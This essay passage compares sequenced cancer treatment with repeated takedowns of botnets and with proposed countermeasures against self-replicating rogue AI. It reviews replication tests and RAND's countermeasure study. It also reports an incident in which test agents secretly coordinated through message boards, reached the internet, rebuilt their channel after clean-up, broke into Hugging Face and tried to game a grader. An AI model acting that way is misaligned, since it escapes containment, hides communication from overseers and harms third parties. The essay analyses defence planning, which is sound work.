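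Microsoft used court orders to have TrickBot's servers shut down. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the initial 69 servers, then 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add. By 18 October, within days of announcing the operation, they had disabled 120 of 128 known servers, or 94%. Microsoft went back to court for new orders as replacements appeared, and in some cases the partners found and disabled a new server in under three hours.

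The repeated strikes on TrickBot came while the network was depleted, as extinction therapy requires, but they all used the same method. They seem to have kept the operators busy. Microsoft reported that the operators were concentrating on rebuilding instead of launching new attacks, and had turned to a rival gang for help. Microsoft said it aimed to disrupt TrickBot around the election, which is easier than destroying it.

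A server count can also be a misleading measure of a botnet's size. Infected computers stay infected when the server that sends them commands goes offline, and a new server may be able to reach them. The 94% figure therefore measures how much of the command system was down on one day in October, and is a much weaker guide to how many computers TrickBot could still use.

The operators soon resumed ransomware attacks with a different program, according to security researchers quoted by TechTarget. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, later counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims since the takedown. TrickBot had therefore survived, but without a matching count from before the takedown, we can't tell how much it had shrunk. A year after the takedown, TrickBot helped restart Emotet.

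### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, Europol, the European Union's police agency, has coordinated a longer series of strikes called Operation Endgame. The targets are mostly programs that criminals use to enter computers before stealing data or installing ransomware. In the first phase, in May 2024, police arrested four suspects, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 internet domains, according to Fortune (2024).

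A year later, police went after new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first phase (Securing Industry, *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*, 2025). They took down about 300 more servers. The targets included Bumblebee, which police had already hit in 2024, and TrickBot, which Microsoft had acted against nearly five years earlier (Riehle, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, 2025). DanaBot, also a target, had resurfaced by November 2025 (TechRadar, *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*).

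Police have also varied their methods. After the first phase of Operation Endgame, they used a seized database to identify customers of the SmokeLoader botnet, then searched homes and made arrests, as ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting* describes. This targets the botnet's income, which its operators can't replace by renting new servers.

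The clearest repeated strike in the series was against StealC, a password-stealing program. Microsoft linked StealC and a companion program, Amadey, to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame*. The authorities struck both programs and a third in June. They acted against 326 servers and restricted the use of more than €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026).

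After the June strike, StealC's operators rebuilt their network. In October the FBI seized Virtualine, a company that had hosted the new network, and in November police took down more than 100 StealC servers. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) notes that the November action brought no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures. Unlike the October seizure, the November takedown largely repeated the June strike.

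It is hard to say whether StealC was still depleted by then, because the June figure of 326 servers covers several programs. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, puts the November total at 102 servers for StealC alone. Most published figures for Endgame are counts of what police seized. To judge whether the strikes are working, researchers would need to count infected computers or attacks before and after each one, as Vu and colleagues did for booters.

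### Why an empty network can fill again

In the cancer models, a population that reaches zero stays there. Emotet came close to zero and returned, because people could start it again. Suppose someone successfully restarts a dead network at random, on average *ρ* times a year. The chance that it is still dead after *t* years is

P = e^(−ρt)

If restarts happen once every two years on average, the restart rate *ρ* is 0.5 per year. The network then has a 61% chance of staying dead for one year and a 22% chance of staying dead for three. Cleaning the last few infected computers does little to change *ρ*, which depends on whether the operators are free, have money and want to continue.

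Computers can also stay infected after a botnet's operators lose control of them. Vu and colleagues report that millions of computers were still infected with Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after defenders had cut them off from its operators. Fully eradicating a botnet requires dealing with both the infected computers and the people who run it.

Arrests are the most direct way to deal with the operators, but many live where the investigating police have no jurisdiction. Another approach is to cut off their income. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue fell significantly, and they moved to cryptocurrency. Potential customers may be easier to reach. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing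 for six months while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

Demand also helps explain why attacks recovered in early 2023 even though the returning booters had lost most of their visitors. Smaller services opened and took some of the business, much as resistant cells take over a treated tumour.

Experts disagree about whether repeated strikes make later ones easier. *Marked for Disruption* warns that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild a more resilient network, which would make the next takedown harder. Carsten Meywirth, head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police, told reporters after the second StealC strike that criminals who rebuild leave new leads for investigators. Both can be true, since the booter operators rebuilt faster with practice, while police traced the new StealC network to its host.

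Repeated strikes may also wear operators down. Two of the booter operators who quit after the first wave put their web addresses and code up for sale or looked for freelance work, and one wrote that the income had become risky and unsustainable. Vu and colleagues also found that users of a popular hacking forum were more worried about arrest than five years earlier. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) sets a goal well short of extinction, which is to keep the market so unstable that casual users give up and only committed criminals remain.

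## Should countermeasures against rogue AI be sequenced in the same way?

The biology gives good reason to follow a first strike quickly, before the survivors multiply. It gives little reason to hold back a second countermeasure that is ready to use, because AI systems might learn from the first strike and share what they learned, which cells can't do. Both conclusions are inferred from tests, models and other populations, since nobody has yet had to remove a rogue AI population from the world's computers.

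### From component tests to working copies

The botnets in the previous section depended on people to rebuild them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population that could rebuild itself without people. In what it calls rogue replication, an AI agent gains the ability to copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, and its copies keep running after the original task has ended. METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published an early account, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. Vermeer (2025) cites METR's account in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* for the scenario in which an AI spreads across the internet and coordinates its copies.

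Tests of whether AI models can replicate themselves have moved quickly from parts of the process to the whole. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, whose 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), setting up the copy on other computers and keeping it there. Five leading models succeeded at many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating. UK AISI, the British government institute that ran the tests, cautioned that a model might pass every task and still fail to combine them.

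The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, had shown models hacking into test machines and starting working copies there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33% (Euronews, 2026), but in those runs they installed Qwen, a freely available model, rather than their own weights.

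In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported that a worm driven by a small language model had spread through an isolated test network. Single attacks often failed, but the worm's copies kept attacking, and it had no central point that defenders could disable. In October, Anthropic found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic also warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto smart ovens and television boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

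A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still rated the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It covered only two studies, both from 2025, so its rating does not take in the newer tests. But its main reservation still applies, which is that neither study showed an AI that kept replicating without human help while it also had to find resources and avoid detection. Making one copy is not enough for growth, because a population grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them, as Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents*.

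People might also release such a population on purpose. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone. If criminals were behind the population, defenders would face the same problem as with Emotet, because someone could restart the population.

### A clean-up that lasted three days

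The closest recorded case to a first strike on misbehaving AI agents happened at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company ran many agents on separate, isolated computers to test how well its models could hack. The agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, which they also used to reach the internet.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the store, OpenAI's security team began a clean-up. It blocked one route of attack, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed. By 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had set up a new message board in a different form. About 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13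 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

This only partly resembles a rebound after a first strike. The agents rebuilt a means of communication, not a population of copies. OpenAI itself supplied the agents by restarting the tests, so the rebound did not depend on a few survivors. The security team had not targeted the message board, because the people leading the response did not know how important it was.

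*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the incident as a running example. According to Sourbut, AI systems have already broken into computers and escaped from the ones meant to contain them, but full escape remains hypothetical.

### Proposed countermeasures

Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the US government. Vermeer considered only technical measures that the United States could take quickly, alone and on a global scale. One of the three, "tool AI", has two versions.

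| Countermeasure | Intended effect | Main costs and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter/killer AI | Finds the rogue AI on infected computers and removes it | People might lose control of it, or restrict it so much that it loses |
| "Digital vermin" | Spreads and uses up the computing power that the rogue AI needs | Highly speculative, and might be hard to remove afterwards |
| Internet shutdown | Slows or stops further copying and coordination | Disrupts finance, public safety and infrastructure, and would probably be incomplete |
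| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Destroys or disrupts electronics and power grids | Vast damage, uncertain effect and a risk of nuclear retaliation |

One nuclear explosion would produce a strong enough electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States would need roughly 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding could cut the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

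Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Even if all twelve cooperated, most lookups would keep working for about a day before failing, because other computers keep local copies of the records. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Vermeer concluded that any such shutdown could contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it, and that people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

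Vermeer thought tool AI somewhat more likely to work than the other options, but found none of the options reliable. The study left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or splitting up a network, though Vermeer expected them to be critical to an overall strategy. These local measures most resemble a second strike in medicine because they can be aimed at a few survivors.

As an example of a layered strategy, Vermeer suggests using tool AI first, then an internet shutdown, with an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort if other measures fail. Holding the pulse in reserve follows the logic of conventional sequential therapy. Vermeer ranked the measures partly by how much damage they would do and did not tie their timing to the number of surviving copies. Applying extinction therapy to them therefore goes beyond the study, and whether it is justified depends on how closely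 a rogue AI population would resemble a tumour.

### Identical copies in different places

In the cancer models, the first drug also removes the rare cells that already resist the second. Copies of a single AI model begin with the same weights, so there would be little variation in resistance for a first strike to remove. A countermeasure that disables one copy should also disable the others, but if it fails against one, it may fail against them all.

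The copies would still differ in where they run. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and two countermeasures each miss 1% of the computers involved, chosen independently at random. On average, one copy survives both. If both countermeasures miss the same 1%, 100 copies survive. These numbers are the same whether the two strikes come together or one after the other. The timing matters only because copies can multiply and adapt between strikes while defenders search for them.

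A rogue population might not consist of identical copies for long. Crawley and Tanaka count as a member any active AI system that joins in and can help add others, including a different model or an existing system that the population recruits. In the Palisade tests, two commercial models installed Qwen, which shows how a population could come to include several kinds of AI. Defenders would then face variety closer to that of a tumour.

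Learning is a bigger difference between cancer cells and AI agents. A cancer cell passes a protective mutation only to its own descendants, and its lineage may die out by chance before the mutation spreads. AI agents that communicate can share a discovery immediately, as the agents at OpenAI did when they used their message board to share ways of reaching the internet. Removing the copy that made the discovery doesn't help if it has already told the others, so small numbers offer less protection than the extinction formula for tumours implies.

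Fewer copies would still take longer to discover a defence. Suppose each copy takes 1,000 days on average to find a defence against the second strike. A population of 10,000 would find one in about two and a half hours, while ten survivors would need about 100 days. This is a good argument for a strong first strike, provided the survivors are working alone and the defence takes trial and error. If they can work it out from what the first strike did, their number matters much less.

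One surviving copy holds the whole model, just as one cancer cell holds a whole genome. A first strike might destroy what the copies have gathered since they began to spread, such as passwords, money and notes. OpenAI's clean-up erased the agents' messages, but new agents recreated the channel within days. Losing things that took months to accumulate would set a population back further.

### Is there a minimum population?

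Crawley and Tanaka's model gives the best theoretical case for striking a small AI population again, because it shows how cooperation between agents could produce a strong Allee effect.

In the model, all *N* agents work together on one attempt to take over more computers. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains *k* new agents for each existing one. Whatever happens, it loses a fraction *L* of its members during the same period, for instance because defenders shut them down. The expected change per period is

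N × [k × p(N) − L]

where *p(N)* is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds. If agents worked separately, that chance would not depend on *N*, and the population would grow or shrink at the same rate whatever its size. Cooperation changes this because more agents can explore more ways into a system and share what they find.

To estimate the benefit, Crawley and Tanaka treated hacking as a search through branching paths. Each further step multiplies the number of paths, so extra agents bring diminishing returns. Their formula is

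p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−g)

Here *p₀* is the success rate measured in a group of *N₀* agents, and *g* describes how much cooperation helps. In the main example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and *g* is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, which it reaches at about 463 agents.

The next table applies these values with *k* set to 1. The last column shows what happens if defenders remove 25% of the agents per period instead of 20%.

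| Agents | Chance of success | Change per period with 20% losses | Change per period with 25% losses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 10% | −10% | −15% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% | −9% |
| 463 | 20% | 0% | −5% |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% | −3% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% | +3% |

If 20% of agents were lost each period, a first strike that cut 10,000 agents to 1,000 would not be enough, because the remainder would slowly grow. A second strike that removed another 60% would leave 400, just below the threshold of 463 under which the population shrinks. This is the pattern from the 2020 tumour simulation. But 400 agents would shrink by only about 0.4% per period, which would leave them a long time to improve. In this model, raising the steady losses after the first strike from 20% to 25% per period would do more than a second strike, because it would raise the threshold to about 2,900.

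Those numbers are not reliable enough to plan around, because the threshold depends heavily on the assumed success rate. If the group of 16 succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to about 244, and at 20% there would be no threshold above 16 agents. If the agents learned a little between strikes, that could therefore undo much of the advantage of having reduced them below the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for discussion and say it does not show whether any current population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI's published results for cooperating agents on security-related tasks stop at groups of 16, although the company has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem.

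The replication tests are evidence against an Allee effect. If one copy of a small model can take over a machine and start another copy unaided, it does not need partners. Each copy needs enough computing power to run, just as each animal needs food, but a need that every member has separately does not by itself create an Allee effect. A shared expense would create one, because a small population could not cover it. If the expense were $100 a day and each member earned $5 a day, the population would need at least 20 members to pay it. Models that run on household devices would have lower expenses, so this kind of minimum may matter less over time.

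### A handful of surviving copies

Without an Allee effect, a small population is easier to eliminate only because it is more likely to die out by chance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that a self-copying AI can persist only if it starts new copies faster than defenders take them down. If *b* is the copying rate and *d* is the removal rate, the chance that *n* independent survivors all leave no lasting descendants is (d/b)^n, the formula from the first section.

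| Removal rate as a share of the copying rate (d/b) | 1 survivor | 3 survivors | 10 survivors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.8% | Practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If defenders can remove copies at least as fast as they appear, the population eventually dies out whatever its size. If they can't, ten surviving copies will probably rebuild the population unless the removal rate is above about 93% of the copying rate.

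The same formula can be used to estimate what a prompt second strike could add. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every 10 days and defenders take 20 days to find and remove one, so that d/b is 0.5. Ten survivors then have a 0.1% chance of dying out. If a second strike removes each survivor with 90% probability, each lineage has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 chance of ending, either in the strike or by luck afterwards. The chance that all ten end is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the defenders wait until the population has regrown to 100, which would take about 46 days, the chance falls to 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

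The fates of real copies would be linked, but the formula assumes they are independent. If the copies all rely on the same security flaw, a software update could remove every one of them at once, so ten survivors would be hardly safer than one. If they share a discovery, it could save all of them. The true odds could be much better or much worse than those in the table.

### Counting the survivors

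A doctor near the nadir has imperfect tests for the remaining cancer, and defenders would have even less information about the remaining agents. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has switched off. Even with access to its own systems, OpenAI missed the second message board for eleven days, and investigators arrived at the figure of 1,200 agents only afterwards.

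Even a good detector can easily miss a few survivors. If a search finds each copy of a rogue AI with 95% probability and 20 copies are left, the chance of finding them all is only 36%. Repeated searches would help if each one had a fresh chance of finding every copy, but not if the same few copies are always out of view. On Pinta, officials twice declared the island clear of goats when hunters had missed some.

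Defenders might be able to time a second strike without counting the remaining copies. Patil and colleagues suggested switching treatments on a fixed date when a doctor cannot predict a patient's nadir, and defenders could likewise launch the second strike after a set number of hours. But they still wouldn't know where the remaining copies were, so the strike would have to reach every computer that might hold one and would lose much of the advantage of being targeted.

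### Defences that work against both strikes

Cross-resistance ruins a sequence of cancer drugs, and several of the proposed countermeasures seem open to the same problem. Vermeer described two ways of disrupting how the internet directs traffic. Both depend on the rogue AI needing services designed for human users, and Vermeer doubted that a very capable system would need them. An AI that could manage without those services would be protected against both methods. Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin also share a weakness, since both have to get into computers that the rogue AI already controls.

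A better pair of countermeasures would act on different things that the population needs. One might remove copies from computers, which raises *d*, while the other cuts off the money, stolen passwords or rented machines that new copies need to start, which lowers *b*. Being hard to find would not protect a copy from losing its income. This reasoning follows the advice to choose cancer drugs that work in different ways, but the antibiotic experiments by Batra and colleagues showed that such advice can be unreliable. Defenders against AI would also have to measure whether surviving one countermeasure made a copy more likely to survive the other.

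High general ability might give an AI cross-resistance to any pair of countermeasures. A tumour cell that pumps out one drug may still be vulnerable to the next, but an AI that can solve unfamiliar problems might overcome both strikes in turn. The comparison with a population of cells therefore weakens as an AI becomes more capable and more like an opponent.

### Foreseeing the second strike

Rogue AI agents could read any published plan for two strikes and prepare for the second before the first began. Cancer cells, by contrast, cannot prepare for a drug they have not been exposed to, and the Galápagos goats could learn only from attacks they had survived. Keeping the second strike secret would be difficult if it required the cooperation of many governments and companies.

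The OpenAI incident offers some evidence of how agents use what they read. Some of the agents looked up the paper and code behind the test they were taking, and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had found each answer as well as whether it was right. They worked for days on ways to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the program did not include that check, so the effort gained them nothing.

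A second strike could therefore still be useful even if the AIs foresaw it. Foresight would help them most against countermeasures that are easy to prepare for, and least against those that work even when expected, such as cutting the power to a building. A population that hid would also copy itself more slowly, much as resistance can slow the growth of cancer cells. Unlike a cell, though, an AI could drop its defence once the danger had passed.

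### Copies in storage

A stored copy of an AI model is even less active than a dormant cancer cell. Until someone or something runs it, it uses no computing power and sends no messages, so defenders have no activity to detect. Crawley and Tanaka do not count stored copies as members of the population, so their *N* could fall to zero while copies that could restart the population remained.

Vermeer listed restoration from backups as one reason a rogue AI might survive an electromagnetic pulse. Models that anyone can download are stored on so many computers that no strike could destroy every copy. Anthropic's October warning concerned such models, which *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes as cheap and freely available.

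Extinction in the biological sense is then impossible, and the restart formula from the botnet section, e^(−ρt), is more useful. To have a 90% chance of five years without a restart, defenders would have to reduce restarts to about one every 47 years. A second strike against the last active copies would do little to help. Fixing the security flaws that let the first population spread would do more, because a restarted copy could take over fewer machines.

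The prospects are better for a company's private model. If one set of weights had been stolen and the company's own copies were secure, destroying all active copies and backups of the stolen weights could end the population for good. Defenders would still have trouble proving that they had found every backup.

### The case for striking in sequence

Collateral damage is the best reason to strike in stages. Every global measure that Vermeer studied carries a serious risk of harm to people who depend on the same computers and networks. If a first strike left ten copies in known places, defenders could switch off those machines and leave the internet running. Vermeer similarly noted that where authorities can identify specific targets, they would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region than to use an electromagnetic pulse.

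This advantage depends on finding the survivors, and the last ones may be expensive to find. On Santiago island, the final thousand goats cost about forty times as much per animal to remove as the rest. The follow-up would spare bystanders, but it might also be slow.

A first strike might also expose the survivors. Copies that lose their computers or their means of communication have to replace them, and doing so could attract attention, as it did when criminals rebuilt the StealC network and left new leads for the police. But the rebuilding may go unnoticed for days. The agents at OpenAI rebuilt their message board in the company's own systems on 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. Defenders would need monitoring in place before the first strike, much as the Galápagos teams put radio-tracked goats among the survivors.

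Uncertainty gives governments another reason to start with a limited countermeasure. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acting as senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set about a week after the first, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Few governments would shut down the internet before they knew who was attacking. A mild first strike does less harm if the diagnosis is wrong, but if the diagnosis is right, it warns the agents and leaves more of them to adapt. The cancer models show a similar drawback, since a weaker first drug usually lowers the best achievable chance of cure.

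### The case for striking at once

Using two countermeasures at once gives survivors no time between them to multiply, learn from the first and prepare for the second. The cancer models already favour giving two drugs together when the patient can tolerate both and few cells resist both. That argument would be stronger for AI, because survivors could share what they learn and recover faster. A tumour takes weeks or months to regrow, while the agents at OpenAI restored their message board within three days of the start of the clean-up.

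The first problem with simultaneous action is that a society may be unable to tolerate two drastic measures at once, just as a patient may be unable to tolerate two full doses. Losing the internet and the power grid together would cripple hospitals, banks and the defenders' own computers. Vermeer warned that such damage might weaken people's response more than it weakened the AI.

Some countermeasures also interfere with each other. Hunter/killer AI would have to spread through the networks that an internet shutdown cuts. Streptomycin probably hindered the phage in a similar way in the experiment by Torres-Barceló and colleagues. Vermeer's example avoids the conflict by sending tool AI out first and restricting the internet afterwards. A sequence is the only sensible choice for this pair, but that is because the two conflict, not because the second should wait for a nadir.

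If defenders use every countermeasure at once and the attempt fails, any survivors will have had a chance to learn about all of them. Holding one back preserves an option, but only if the survivors cannot guess what it is and the defenders can still use it after the damage caused by the other measures.

These arguments favour a compromise in which each strike in the sequence is itself a combination of measures, an option that Dabi and colleagues noted for cancer treatment. Defenders could begin with every measure that is tolerable, compatible and ready, such as removing copies, cancelling stolen passwords and closing the security flaws that the AI uses. They would prepare the follow-up beforehand and launch it as soon as they had located survivors, without waiting for signs of regrowth. Waiting longer would make sense only if defenders learned more about where the copies were than the copies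 learned about the next strike.

Cloud companies, network operators and governments would need to agree on such a plan in advance, because no single body can order a shutdown everywhere. Vermeer argued that coordination before a crisis could allow rapid local and regional responses instead of a drastic global one. AI companies may have begun this work. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are drawing up contingency plans and rehearsing for a runaway AI.
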